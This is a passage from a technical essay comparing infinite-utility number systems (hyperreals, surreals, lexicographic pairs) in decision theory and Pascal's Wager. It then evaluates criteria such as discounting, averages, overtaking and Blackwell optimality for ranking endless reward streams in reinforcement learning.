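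The conditions don't determine whether the odd or the even positions are large. The economist Peter Hammond (1997), in *Non-Archimedean Subjective Probabilities in Decision Theory and Games*, finds this construction too strange for decision theory. If we divide the positions into a million interleaved sets, each containing every millionth position, exactly one of them is large, although it looks just like the others. Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, adds that logicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist but that nobody can concretely exhibit one. But the choice of ultrafilter doesn't affect a comparison between, say, $\omega/2+5$ and $\omega/3+1{,}000$, because from some position onwards the first is always ahead.

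### Surreals: cuts between earlier numbers

The surreal numbers, which John Conway discovered while studying games such as Go, can be constructed without an ultrafilter. Each surreal number is a cut $\{L\,|\,R\}$ between two sets of earlier numbers, where every number in $L$ is smaller than every number in $R$. The cut stands for the earliest number that lies between the two sets.

On day 0 there are no earlier numbers, so both sets are empty and the only cut is $\{\,|\,\}=0$. Day 1 adds $\{0\,|\,\}=1$ and $\{\,|\,0\}=-1$. Day 2 adds $\{1\,|\,\}=2$, $\{0\,|\,1\}=\tfrac12$ and their negatives. After all the finite days, the sets can be infinite, which gives us the remaining real numbers and also

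$$\omega=\{0,1,2,\ldots\,|\,\}, \qquad \frac1\omega=\{0\,|\,1,\tfrac12,\tfrac14,\ldots\}.$$

The next day brings $\omega-1=\{0,1,2,\ldots\,|\,\omega\}$ and $\omega+1=\{0,1,2,\ldots,\omega\,|\,\}$. Later days bring $\omega/2$, $\sqrt\omega$, $\omega^2$ and so on, without end.

To add $x$ and $y$, we replace either one with a member of its left set and put the resulting sums on the left, then do the same with the right sets and put those sums on the right. For $1+\omega$, this gives $0+\omega$ and $1+0, 1+1, 1+2, \ldots$ on the left and nothing on the right. So $1+\omega=\{1,2,3,\ldots,\omega\,|\,\}$, which is $\omega+1$. The order of addition doesn't matter for surreals, but it does for Cantor's ordinals.

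We form the negative of a number by swapping its two sets and reversing all the signs, so $-\omega=\{\,|\,0,-1,-2,\ldots\}$. Adding this to $\omega$ gives a cut with $n-\omega$ on the left and $\omega-n$ on the right, for every whole number $n$. Everything on the left is negative and everything on the right is positive, so the earliest number between them is 0, and $\omega-\omega=0$.

### The coin flips again

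We can now recalculate the expected utilities of Chen and Rubio's six coin flips, using $\omega$ for the infinite gain and $-\omega$ for the infinite loss. From best to worst, they are:

| Gamble | Expected utility | The same value as a pair |
|---|---|---|
| $G_5$ | $0.8\omega$ | (0.8, 0) |
| $G_2$ | $0.5\omega+5{,}000$ | (0.5, 5,000) |
| $G_1$ | $0.5\omega$ | (0.5, 0) |
| $G_3$ | $0.5\omega-5{,}000$ | (0.5, −5,000) |
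| $G_4$ | 0 | (0, 0) |
| $G_6$ | $-0.8\omega$ | (−0.8, 0) |

Dominance holds again, so $G_2$ beats $G_1$, which beats $G_3$. Dominance holds in general because if the agent has a probability $p$ of winning a prize, replacing it with one worth $d$ more raises the expected utility by $pd$. That is positive whenever $p$ and $d$ are, whatever the other prizes are worth. Pascal's coin-tosser also no longer ties with someone who wagers for God outright. If God's existence has an ordinary positive probability, tossing the coin lowers expected utility by half of an infinite amount.

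The last column of the table shows that these are the lexicographic utilities in a different notation. The difference between $a+b\omega$ and $c+d\omega$ is

$$(a-c)+(b-d)\,\omega.$$

If $b$ is greater than $d$, the difference $(a-c)+(b-d)\omega$ is positive whatever the finite part $a-c$ is. If $b$ equals $d$, the difference is $a-c$. So numbers of the form $a+b\omega$ are ordered exactly like the pairs $(b,a)$, and an agent that faces only ordinary probabilities makes the same choices with either. Each further level in a list corresponds to a higher power of $\omega$.

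We may not need such enormous number systems. Hammond thinks we should use as few new numbers as possible. The smallest system that contains the reals, allows division and includes one infinitesimal $\varepsilon$ consists of fractions of ordinary polynomials in $\varepsilon$, such as $(2+3\varepsilon)/(1+\varepsilon^2)$. Its order is in effect lexicographic too. If we write $\omega$ for $1/\varepsilon$, the system contains every number in the table, and it requires neither an ultrafilter nor infinitely many days of construction.

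### Representation theorems

Being able to calculate an expected utility doesn't show that an agent should maximise it, as Edward McClennen pointed out. Chen and Rubio therefore prove a surreal version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. It covers lotteries over finitely many outcomes, whose probabilities can be any surreal numbers from 0 to 1, including infinitesimals. An agent's preferences have a surreal-valued expected utility if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy two altered axioms:

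- Continuity*: there must still be a mixture that exactly balances the middle lottery, but its probability may be any surreal number from 0 to 1.
- Independence*: ordinary independence must also hold for mixtures in infinitesimal proportions.

As in the original proof, an outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome that the agent values equally with the outcome itself. For our agent, this chance might be $1/\omega$ for $F$ and $2/\omega$ for two units of reward. This answers Sobel's complaint about a scale that stops at salvation. Worldly goods now have different infinitesimal utilities instead of all having utility 0, so one scale can rank them all.

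The restriction to finitely many outcomes matters because no one has found a general way to add up infinitely many surreal numbers. Chen and Rubio leave cases like the St Petersburg game to future work.

Herzberg's theorem also concerns finitely many outcomes, but uses hyperreal utilities and probabilities. It confirms Sobel's 1996 conjecture. Its weaker continuity axiom requires that if $A$ is better than $B$ and $B$ is better than $C$, then some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is better than $B$ and another is worse. The probabilities in these mixtures may be infinitely close to 0 or 1. The axiom does not require any mixture to be exactly as good as $B$.

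Herzberg gets the exact balance from the transfer principle, which carries a large class of true statements about the real numbers over to the hyperreals. The original theorem is one of these statements, so its hyperreal version is also true. But the principle applies only to "internal" preferences, roughly those we can define using ordinary functions and particular hyperreal numbers.

An example shows why the theorem needs this condition. Suppose an agent prefers a gamble on $I$ to $F$ if the chance of $I$ is greater than every infinitesimal, and prefers $F$ if it is infinitesimal. There is no largest infinitesimal chance, because doubling one gives another, and there is no smallest chance greater than every infinitesimal. So some gambles on $I$ are better than $F$ and others are worse, but none is exactly as good. These preferences are not internal, so the theorem excludes them. Chen and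 Rubio's axiom excludes them directly, by requiring that some gamble on $I$ be exactly as good as $F$.

Hammond had already stated a similar result, using an exact-balance axiom like Chen and Rubio's, for any number system that extends the reals and keeps their algebra and order. So the theorem depends less on the choice between hyperreals and surreals than on whether the agent has suitable preferences about infinitesimal chances.

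### Infinitesimal chances

Hájek stresses that representing utilities as pairs is not equivalent to representing them as infinite numbers, because the two differ on infinitesimal chances. With infinite numbers, a $1/\omega$ chance of a prize worth $\omega$ has an expected utility of 1, so it is as good as $F$. In the lexicographic account, the same gamble has a utility of $(1/\omega,\,0)$, which is better than any finite reward because even an infinitesimal advantage in the first entry outweighs any difference in the second.

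In Pascal's Wager, an infinitesimal probability of God's existence can therefore cancel the infinite reward. Suppose the probability is $1/\omega$ and salvation is worth $\omega$. If a religious life is worth 0 when God doesn't exist, and a secular life is worth 5 either way, wagering for God is worth 1 and wagering against is worth 5. With a probability of $1/\sqrt\omega$, which is also infinitesimal but infinitely larger than $1/\omega$, wagering for God would be worth $\sqrt\omega$, and the Wager would succeed. Hájek mentions that infinitesimal probabilities can arise from spreading belief evenly over infinitely many incompatible hypotheses about which God to worship.

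Chen and Rubio give two examples to show that infinitesimal probabilities make sense. Rene is offered a free ticket in a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number. She would rather have the ticket than not, but she wouldn't pay anything for it, so her probability of winning must be positive but smaller than every positive real number. Blaise has a ticket to salvation that he wouldn't sell at any price. After seeing a lot of evidence that it is fake, he is willing to sell it for a finite sum, but not to give it away. Chen and Rubio infer that his probability that the ticket is genuine is now infinitesimal.

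Blaise's case is less convincing than Rene's. Ordinary evidence multiplies the odds by finite factors. Enough of it could lower his probability that the ticket is genuine from one in ten to one in a trillion, but no finite amount could make it infinitesimal. He would need evidence that was infinitely less likely if the ticket were genuine than if it were not. Without that, the better explanation for his selling the ticket is that he doesn't value salvation infinitely.

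Infinitesimal chances also bring back a problem that real-valued utilities have. Theresa, who believes in Odin slightly more than in Ra, was supposed to refuse any bribe to change sides. But if her confidence in Odin exceeds her confidence in Ra by only $1/\omega$, and either god's afterlife is worth $\omega$, then siding with Odin is worth just one unit more, and she should accept a bribe of two units. Chen and Rubio acknowledge this limitation, which follows from Continuity*. Lexicographic pairs can represent a Theresa who would refuse even then, but surreal numbers cannot, because a small enough chance of any infinite prize is worth only a finite amount.

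### ω, 2ω or √ω?

Nothing we have said about our agent explains why $I$ should be worth $\omega$ rather than $2\omega$ or $\sqrt\omega$. Hájek considers this choice arbitrary. Herzberg replies that it is no more arbitrary than the choice of scale for any utility function, since we can always change the unit and the zero point.

That answer is incomplete. Doubling every utility changes only the unit, but changing $u(I)$ from $\omega$ to $2\omega$ while keeping $Z$ at 0 and $F$ at 1 changes the agent's preferences. An agent with $u(I)=\omega$ is indifferent between $F$ and a $1/\omega$ chance of $I$, whereas an agent with $u(I)=2\omega$ is indifferent between $F$ and a $1/(2\omega)$ chance of $I$. Hammond's result shows that once an agent has the required preferences about infinitesimal chances, we can choose only the scale and zero point of its utilities, and fixing $Z$ and $F$ settles both.

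For an agent that faces only ordinary probabilities, though, the choice is harmless. The utilities of its lotteries have the form $a+b\,u(I)$, where $a$ and $b$ are real, and any positive infinite value of $u(I)$ puts them in the same order. The size of an infinite utility affects such an agent only when there is another infinite utility to compare it with:

| Change, with $F$ and $Z$ fixed | Effect on choices with ordinary probabilities |
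|---|---|
| $I$ from $\omega$ to $2\omega$, $\sqrt\omega$ or $\omega+1{,}000$, with no other infinite outcome | None |
| Infinite gain and loss from $\pm\omega$ to $\pm2\omega$ | None |
| Infinite loss from $-\omega$ to $-2\omega$, gain still $\omega$ | To risk the loss, the agent needs a 2/3 chance of the gain instead of 1/2 |
| Infinite loss from $-\omega$ to $-\omega^2$, gain still $\omega$ | The agent won't risk the loss at any ordinary probability |

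The last two rows compare the gamble with getting $Z$ for certain. The size of the loss can also change the ranking of the six coin flips. With a loss of $-2\omega$, the order in the earlier table stays the same, but with a loss of $-4\omega$, $G_5$ is worth $0.5\omega$ and ties with $G_1$. If the loss is $-\omega^2$, $G_5$ is worse than getting nothing, even though it offers a 90% chance of the infinite gain.

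Neither ordinary choices nor the meaning of "infinite" therefore determines how much $I$ is worth, but they don't need to. An agent's preferences about infinitesimal chances would determine it, provided that the agent could tell a $1/\omega$ chance from a $1/(2\omega)$ chance. It's hard to say what would make the chance of winning an actual lottery one rather than the other.

### Hájek's dilemma

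Hájek has a deeper objection to giving salvation a utility of $\omega$. Pascal thought of salvation as the best possible thing ("If you gain, you gain all") and said that adding one to infinity does not increase it. Hájek concludes that the utility of salvation should be reflexive under addition, meaning that $I+x=I$ for every finite $x$. But for the Wager to work, salvation must also be better than a chance of it, so $pI$ has to be less than $I$ for every probability $p$ below 1.

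The value $\infty$ satisfies the first requirement but not the second. Adding to it makes no difference, but neither does halving it, so all the mixed strategies tie and the argument is invalid. With $\omega$, the mixed strategies no longer tie, but $\omega+1$ is better than $\omega$. Moreover, $\omega^2$ is infinitely greater than $\omega$, and $\omega^3$ is infinitely greater than $\omega^2$. Salvation is then far from the best thing possible, and is as negligible compared with $\omega^2$ as worldly goods are compared with salvation. Hájek saw no prospect of finding a value that meets both requirements.

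He considers the suggestion that people have a saturation point, beyond which they could not appreciate further reward. Salvation could then be the best thing a person can enjoy, even if its utility were $\omega$ or just a large finite number. But we could ask why God would create people with that saturation point when a higher one was possible.

Herzberg answers the dilemma by constructing a number system that meets both requirements. It consists of the real numbers and a value $qI$ for every $q$ above 0 and up to 1. Each $qI$ is greater than every real number, and $qI$ is less than $rI$ whenever $q$ is less than $r$. For a real number $x$, the rule for averages is

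$$(1-r)\,x+r\,(qI)=(rq)\,I.$$

Finite amounts are therefore negligible next to infinite ones, while a half chance of salvation is worth $\tfrac12 I$, which is less than $I$. Nothing in the system is greater than $I$. The construction is possible because $I+I$ is undefined. If $I+I$ equalled $I$, dividing by 2 would make $I$ equal to $\tfrac12 I$.

The disadvantage is that finite amounts disappear even when they should count. $G_1$, $G_2$ and $G_3$ are all worth $\tfrac12 I$, so dominance fails just as it did with $\infty$. Herzberg's theorem for these values assumes that the agent is indifferent among all outcomes except salvation. He defends this assumption for a believer who thinks that God leaves unbelievers alone rather than punishing them, and that the benefits of a religious life make up for its sacrifices. The assumption is false of a reward maximiser, which prefers $F$ to $Z$. And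 we wouldn't need infinite utility to represent the preferences of an agent that was indifferent among all other outcomes. We could use a utility of 1 for salvation and 0 for everything else, and the theorem in fact assumes ordinary continuity.

Bartha's utility ratios, which Herzberg also counts as an answer to the dilemma, do better. Relative to salvation, a small extra benefit adds nothing and a half chance of salvation is worth only 1/2, but other ratios still represent preferences among finite rewards.

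Chen and Rubio reject the objection itself. Hájek treats $\omega^2$ as the utility of something conceivable, but perhaps nothing has that utility. We could give an apple a utility of $\omega$ and salvation a utility of $\omega^2$ without changing any preference. Something is better than salvation only if the agent prefers some possible outcome to salvation. Similarly, with ordinary utilities, giving the Cardiff holiday a utility of 1 doesn't imply that there is a holiday with a utility of 2.

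This reply seems right, and we can take it further. Hájek's first requirement assumes that the utility of salvation together with an apple is the utility of salvation plus the utility of the apple. Expected utility theory doesn't require this, because it adds utilities only when averaging over the possible results of a lottery. "Salvation with an apple" is a separate outcome, whose utility depends on how much the agent likes it. If the apple makes no difference to someone in heaven, both outcomes can have a utility of $\omega$. Nothing is then better than salvation, and a half chance of it still has a utility of only $\omega/2$.

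So the dilemma is an objection to reading Pascal's remarks about infinity as rules of arithmetic for utilities, but not to infinite utility itself. Herzberg doubts that Pascal held the view in question anyway. The New Testament describes ranks in heaven, and even a saved person would presumably be happier if their loved ones were saved too.

### Alexander's non-Archimedean tasks

The theories so far start from an agent's preferences. Alexander starts from the tasks we might set an agent in reinforcement learning, and argues that real-valued rewards cannot accurately measure some of these tasks.

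The argument relies on the fact that no real number can be significantly greater than every term of an infinite sequence in which each term is significantly less than the next. Here "significantly less" means lower by at least some fixed positive number $r$. The terms rise by at least $nr$ after $n$ steps, so they eventually pass any real number.

Some things seem to be structured differently from the real numbers. There could be an endless series of songs, each significantly more beautiful than the one before, and another song significantly more beautiful than all of them. For readers who doubt this, Alexander gives a mathematical example. It starts with the usual axioms of arithmetic and forms a series of stronger theories by repeatedly adding the claim that the previous theory is consistent. One further theory adds the claim that the whole series is consistent, and is stronger than every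 theory in it. If an agent's task is to write down strong theories, no real-valued reward can increase significantly at each step of the series and still be significantly higher for the last theory.

The weak point is requiring every significant difference to correspond to a gap of at least $r$. Without that minimum, we can give the theories in the series rewards of 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and give the last theory 1. Every stronger theory then gets a higher reward. Alexander recognises that real numbers can preserve the order in this way, but regards the shrinking gaps as misleading.

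Whether they are misleading depends on which gambles the agent should accept, and the order of the theories doesn't determine that. If every step in the series matters equally, so that each theory is exactly as good as an even chance of the one before it or the one after it, then the last theory is an infinite outcome in our sense, and real-valued utilities fail. But the fact that each theory is "significantly stronger" than the one before it is not enough reason to value the steps equally.

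Alexander's example with two buttons avoids this difficulty. The red button always gives one unit of reward. The blue button gives an infinite reward on presses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and nothing on the others. Replacing the infinite reward with a million units works at first, but after press 1,048,576 the next prize is another 1,048,576 presses away, and the red button would give more reward in that time. Any other fixed finite reward also fails eventually. We could make the blue prizes grow with the waits, but Alexander objects that this means writing the correct behaviour into the reward by hand, which is possible only in environments simple enough for us to understand completely.

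The example shows that no fixed finite reward can replace an infinite one for an agent that goes on acting without limit. If we know the maximum number of presses, a large enough finite reward will do. The example doesn't require surreal rewards, since the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) work just as well.

Alexander concludes that reinforcement learning with real-valued rewards will probably not lead to artificial general intelligence, because such an intelligence could at least attempt these tasks. The argument is missing a step, because an agent can understand and attempt a task even if the rewards that trained it are a poor measure of success at that task.

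Alexander's two remedies are to tell the agent which of two actions is preferable, instead of giving it numbers, and to change the number system. He thinks hyperreals will probably never be practical as rewards, because nobody can exhibit the ultrafilter used to construct them. Formal Laurent series are a more concrete option. These are sums such as $5\varepsilon^{-1}-2+3\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is infinitesimal. To compare two of them, we look at the first coefficient that differs, so they too are lexicographic lists in another notation.

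These series have infinitely many levels but nothing above them all. For the agent that values each extra ring of a bell infinitely more than all the earlier ones, we could give one ring a utility of $\varepsilon^{-1}$, two rings $\varepsilon^{-2}$, and so on. But if the agent also considered some other outcome infinitely better than any finite number of rings, no series would be large enough to represent that outcome's utility. The surreals include a number that is large enough, $\omega^\omega$, which is greater than every finite power of $\omega$. Alexander therefore considers the surreals the most promising system for fully general rewards, although he hesitates to call them practical, since a program would need elaborate symbolic machinery to calculate with any but the simplest surreals.

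## Endless streams of finite reward

When finite rewards arrive forever, an agent may have to rank endless histories whose totals are all infinite, and a value for the single outcome $I$ doesn't help it to do so. We can test each proposal on four streams of reward:

- the ones: 1, 1, 1, 1, …
- the twos: 2, 2, 2, 2, …
- the head start: 5, 1, 1, 1, …
- the late start: 0, 1, 1, 1, …

Dominance ranks the twos and the head start above the ones, and the ones above the late start. It doesn't settle the choice between the twos and the head start, because the head start is better at the first step and worse at every later one. Most people would pick the twos, which are three units behind after the first step but gain one unit at every later step.

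The plain sum is infinite for all four. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, treat infinite totals as incomparable rather than equal, but this doesn't help the agent choose either. Other criteria give the following values:

| Criterion | Ones | Twos | Head start | Late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | $\infty$ | $\infty$ | $\infty$ | $\infty$ |
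| Discounted sum, $\gamma=0.99$ | 100 | 200 | 104 | 99 |
| Average per step | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total after $n$ steps | $n$ | $2n$ | $n+4$ | $n-1$ |
| Discounted sum, any $\gamma<1$ | $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$ | $\frac{2}{1-\gamma}$ | $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+4$ | $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-1$ |
| Ord's infinite sum | $\omega$ | $2\omega$ | $\omega+4$ | $\omega-1$ |

### Discounting

A reward of $c$ at every step has a discounted sum of $c/(1-\gamma)$, so at $\gamma=0.99$ the stream of ones is worth 100 and the stream of twos 200. The agent doesn't discount the first step, so the head start adds 4 to the sum and the late start subtracts 1.

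If no reward is larger than $r_{\max}$, no return can exceed $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 100, and only the stream of ones reaches it. The twos and the head start pass 100 because they include larger rewards. Infinite reward therefore never arises for such an agent, however long it acts, so real-valued utilities represent its preferences and continuity holds. The distant future hardly matters to it, since in this example all the rewards after the first thousand steps together add at most about 0.0043 to its return.

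Whether this is a good description of the agent depends on where the discount factor comes from. Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish discounting that is part of the task from discounting added to keep the sums finite. Suppose the task has a 1% chance of ending after each step, whatever the agent does. Then the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted sum with a discount factor of 0.99, so an agent that cares equally about early and late rewards should use that factor.

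Even this justification requires the agent to know the chance of ending. Ord points out that if this chance is constant but uncertain, the expected duration can become infinite again. Each chance above 0 gives a finite expected duration, but if the agent thinks every value between 0 and 1% is equally likely, the average of these durations is infinite.

If the task has no such risk, discounting changes the agent's preferences. With a discount factor of 0.99, it prefers one unit of reward now to two units 70 steps later. Its ranking of endless streams also depends on the exact discount factor. At $\gamma=0.5$, the stream with the head start is worth 6 and the stream of twos is worth 4. The stream of twos is worth more only when $\gamma$ exceeds 0.75. Ord objects to adopting a preference for early reward just to avoid infinite totals, because it also changes the ranking of finite streams that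 caused no trouble.

### Averages and running totals

The average criterion divides the total after $n$ steps by $n$ and takes the limit as $n$ grows. It ranks the twos first without favouring early rewards. But it ties the other three streams, because a fixed difference in total, divided by $n$, shrinks to zero. A stream that started with a million units instead of five would still tie. Boone and Tuynman (2026) call the average "often too asymptotic" for this kind of reason in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*.

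Two streams can also have the same average when their totals differ by an infinite amount. Suppose a stream gives one unit of reward at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and nothing at other steps. Its total is infinite, but the rewards become so rare that its average is 0, the same as for a stream that never gives any reward.

The overtaking criterion compares running totals instead. One stream is better than another if, from some step onwards, its running total stays higher. The twos and the head start both total 8 units after four steps, and the twos are ahead from the fifth step on. The head start is always four units ahead of the ones, which are always one unit ahead of the late start. Overtaking therefore ranks all four streams, with the twos first, followed by the head start, the ones and the late start.

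It cannot rank streams that keep exchanging the lead. Here are two, with their running totals:

| Rewards | Running totals |
|---|---|
| 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … | 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, 6, … |
| 1, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, … | 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, … |

The first stream is one unit ahead after every odd step and one unit behind after every even step, so neither stays ahead permanently.

### Discount factors close to 1

*Discrete Dynamic Programming* (Blackwell, 1962) uses discounting without committing to a particular discount factor, by treating the undiscounted problem as a limiting case of the discounted one. A policy is now called Blackwell optimal if it is best at every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. Blackwell proved that such a policy always exists in a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. Among our four streams, the twos are best at every $\gamma$ above 0.75, so a policy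 that produced them would be Blackwell optimal.

We can see what this criterion measures by writing the discounted value of a policy as

$$V_\gamma=\frac{g}{1-\gamma}+h+e(\gamma).$$

Here $g$ is the policy's average reward, often called its gain. The finite number $h$, called the bias, measures how much more reward the policy collects than it would by receiving $g$ at every step. The error $e(\gamma)$ shrinks to 0 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For our streams the error is exactly 0, and $(g,h)$ is $(1,0)$ for the ones, $(2,0)$ for the twos, $(1,4)$ for the head start and $(1,-1)$ for the late start.

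Now subtract the value of one policy from that of another:

$$V_\gamma-V'_\gamma=\frac{g-g'}{1-\gamma}+(h-h')+\text{a vanishing error}.$$

If the averages differ, the first term grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1 and eventually outweighs any difference in bias. If the averages are equal, the first term is 0 and the ranking depends on the bias. So the agent compares averages first and uses the bias only to break ties. This ranking is lexicographic, even though every reward is finite.

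*When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?* (2023) shows how close to 1 the discount factor must be for the average to take priority. The discounted value differs from $g/(1-\gamma)$ by at most the span of the bias (the gap between the bias's highest and lowest values across the states). The twos have a span of 0, the head start has a span of 4, and their averages differ by 1. The twos must therefore have the higher discounted value once $1/(1-\gamma)$ is greater than 4, which again gives a threshold of $\gamma = 0.75$.

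Two policies can tie on both average and bias. Rewards of 2, 0, 0, … and 1, 1, 0, 0, … both have an average of 0 and a bias of 2, but their discounted sums are 2 and $1+\gamma$, so the first is better at every discount factor below 1. In 1969, Arthur Veinott dealt with such ties by extending the expansion to terms in $1-\gamma$, its square and so on. Each extra term adds a level of optimality and breaks some ties that the earlier terms left. Dewanto and Gallagher, and Martin Puterman in his 1994 textbook on Markov decision processes, explain that a policy that is optimal at every level is Blackwell optimal. Veinott showed that a finite process needs only finitely many levels.

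Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg (1985), in *Sensitivity-Analysis in Discounted Markovian Decision Problems*, make the connection with infinite numbers explicit. They write the values of policies as ratios of polynomials in an interest rate $\rho=(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, and count a ratio as positive if it is positive for every sufficiently small $\rho$ above 0. This makes $\rho$ behave as an infinitesimal and gives the kind of number system that Hammond recommended. They run the simplex method, a standard optimisation algorithm, with these ratios in place of real numbers, and it finds a Blackwell-optimal policy.

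So continuity can fail even when no reward is larger than 5. Suppose the agent can have the head start for certain, or a gamble that gives the twos with probability $p$ and the late start otherwise. At a discount factor of 0.99 the gamble is exactly as good when $p=5/101$, or about 1 in 20. In general the balancing probability is

$$p=\frac{5(1-\gamma)}{2-\gamma},$$

which falls to 0 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. An agent that ranks gambles by their values at all discount factors close enough to 1 will therefore accept any positive chance of the twos, however small. It treats one extra unit per step as infinitely more important than a few extra units at the start.

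In practice the discount factor may need to be extremely close to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) gives examples with $n$ states in which $1/(1-\gamma)$ must be of the order of $2^{n/3}$ before discounting reliably picks a Blackwell-optimal policy. Dewanto and Gallagher add that if the discount factor is too close to 1, a computer with limited precision can lose the small terms that break ties.

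Blackwell's method also ranks the two streams that keep exchanging the lead. The stream that begins with 2 has a higher discounted sum at every $\gamma$ below 1, by $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$, because its rewards come slightly earlier. But the method cannot rank every pair of streams. For example, suppose one stream alternates blocks of 0s and 1s, each block ten times as long as the one before, and another gives half a unit at every step. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the stream with the higher discounted sum keeps switching, infinitely many times. This cannot happen between two stationary policies in a finite process, because their values are ratios of polynomials in $\gamma$, and the difference between two such ratios changes sign only finitely many times.

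### Ord's infinite sums

Ord gives each stream its own infinite number. Since a hyperreal number is a sequence of real numbers (with a rule for when two sequences are equal), we can take a stream's running totals as its value. The ones give (1, 2, 3, …), which is $\omega$, and the twos give (2, 4, 6, …), which is $2\omega$. The head start gives (5, 6, 7, …), which is $\omega+4$, and the late start gives (0, 1, 2, …), which is $\omega-1$.

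Adding $c$ to a single reward raises the value by $c$, and adding $c$ to every reward raises it by $c\omega$, so finite improvements still count alongside infinite ones. The method also allows smaller infinite values. A stream with reward 1 at square-numbered steps and 0 elsewhere is worth about $\sqrt\omega$, which is more than any finite reward but infinitely less than the value of a stream with reward 1 at every step.

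For our four streams, replacing $1/(1-\gamma)$ with $\omega$ in the discounted value gives Ord's value. This doesn't hold in general. The stream 1, 2, 3, … has a discounted sum of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, so the replacement gives $\omega^2$, but Ord's value is $\omega(\omega+1)/2$.

The method gives the same ranking as overtaking wherever overtaking gives one. If one stream's running total eventually stays ahead of another's, its hyperreal value is higher whichever ultrafilter we use. Ord concedes that overtaking is simpler if we only want to rank streams. Hyperreal values are useful if we also want to know how much better one stream is, or to calculate expected values. For example, an even chance of the twos or the late start is worth $1.5\omega-0.5$.

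When two streams' running totals keep overtaking each other, the streams' order depends on the ultrafilter. In our earlier example, the differences between the running totals are (1, −1, 1, −1, …). This sequence equals 1 if the odd positions form a large set and −1 if the even positions do, and the streams don't determine which set is large. The values given by different ultrafilters can even differ by an infinite amount. In Ord's example, the sum $1-2+3-4+\cdots$ equals $\omega/2+1/2$ on some ultrafilters and $-\omega/2$ on others.

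Ord considers leaving such sums undefined, or choosing one ultrafilter and accepting whatever is true on it, but prefers to accept only claims that are true on every ultrafilter. On this approach, the sum $1-2+3-4+\cdots$ is definitely infinite, and adding 7 to one of its terms definitely makes it 7 larger, but it is indeterminate whether the sum is positive.

Ord also acknowledges having no principled reason to stop the sum at $\omega$ rather than at some other infinite number. One possible reply is that $\omega$ is an arbitrary unit, like the platinum rod that once defined the metre. This reply works for our four streams, because summing to $2\omega$ instead would give them values of $2\omega$, $4\omega$, $2\omega+4$ and $2\omega-1$, which are in the same order.

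But the reply fails for the streams that exchange the lead. The number $2\omega$ is the sequence (2, 4, 6, …), so a sum up to it always stops after an even step, and the stream beginning with 1 has the larger sum on every ultrafilter. If we sum to $2\omega-1$, we always stop after an odd step, and the other stream has the larger sum. The choice of endpoint can therefore reverse a preference, which a choice of unit never does.

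The method doesn't determine how to value a single infinitely good outcome, as Ord also notes. An agent that could have either $I$ or the stream of ones would still need to decide which is better. We also can't safely include infinite rewards in the sum. A reward of $\omega$ at every step would seem to be worth $\omega\times\omega=\omega^2$, but that is already the value of the stream 1, 3, 5, …, which has running totals 1, 4, 9, … and is worse at every step.

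### Pareto, reordering and completeness

Economists face the same problem when they compare policies by their effects on an endless series of generations. They have studied two conditions that look hard to reject:

- Strong Pareto: if one stream is at least as good at every step and better at some step, it is better overall.
- Finite Anonymity: rearranging finitely many rewards doesn't change a stream's value.

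The first condition means that every reward counts, and the second that its timing doesn't matter. Ord reports that work by Zame (2007), Lauwers (2010) and Dubey (2011) shows that any ranking satisfying both conditions either leaves some pairs of streams unranked or depends on the axiom of choice. This axiom lets us pick one member from each of infinitely many sets even if we have no rule for picking. A ranking that depends on it may exist mathematically, but nobody can write down a rule that gives its ordering of every pair.

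Each criterion gives up something different:

| Criterion | Strong Pareto? | Finite Anonymity? | Ranks every pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting at 0.99, bounded rewards | Yes | No | Yes |
| Average | No | Yes | No |
| Overtaking | Yes | Yes | No |
| Discount factors close to 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Ord's sum with a chosen ultrafilter | Yes | Yes | Yes, using the axiom of choice |

Swapping the first two rewards of the head start lowers its value from 104 to 103.96 at a discount factor of 0.99. Blackwell's method also ranks the stream higher when the 5 comes first, since the difference is $4(1-\gamma)$, which is positive at every discount factor below 1. This is a preference about timing, although it never outweighs a difference in average or bias. The average criterion fails Strong Pareto because it ranks the stream of ones equal to the late start, and it leaves some pairs unranked because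 some streams have no average.

Strengthening Finite Anonymity to cover infinite rearrangements would contradict Strong Pareto. If we change the first 0 in the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … to a 1, the new stream is better by Strong Pareto. But both streams contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so we can rearrange one into the other, and the strengthened axiom would make them equally good.

An agent that accepts Strong Pareto must also count a delay as a loss. The late start is the stream of ones with the first reward taken away, so it is worse by Strong Pareto. The same stream can be described as the ones with an empty step inserted at the beginning, and we might then think it equally good, since the agent loses nothing and only has to wait, but redescribing the stream doesn't change its ranking.

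### What preference axioms say about discounting

So far we have chosen a criterion and looked at the rankings it gives. Bowling and colleagues work in the other direction, and ask which preferences lead to discounted reward. Their extra axiom, Temporal $\gamma$-Indifference, concerns what happens when we put a step $t$ in front of a history. For any lotteries $A$ and $B$ over histories, it requires that

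$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B\;\sim\;\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A,$$

where $t\cdot A$ is the step $t$ followed by $A$, and $\sim$ means "is exactly as good as". In terms of utility, this says that putting $t$ first multiplies the difference between $A$ and $B$ by $\gamma(t)$. If $\gamma(t)$ is 1, the agent doesn't mind which of two equally likely histories we delay, even if it likes one of them much more.

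Together with the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, this gives

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

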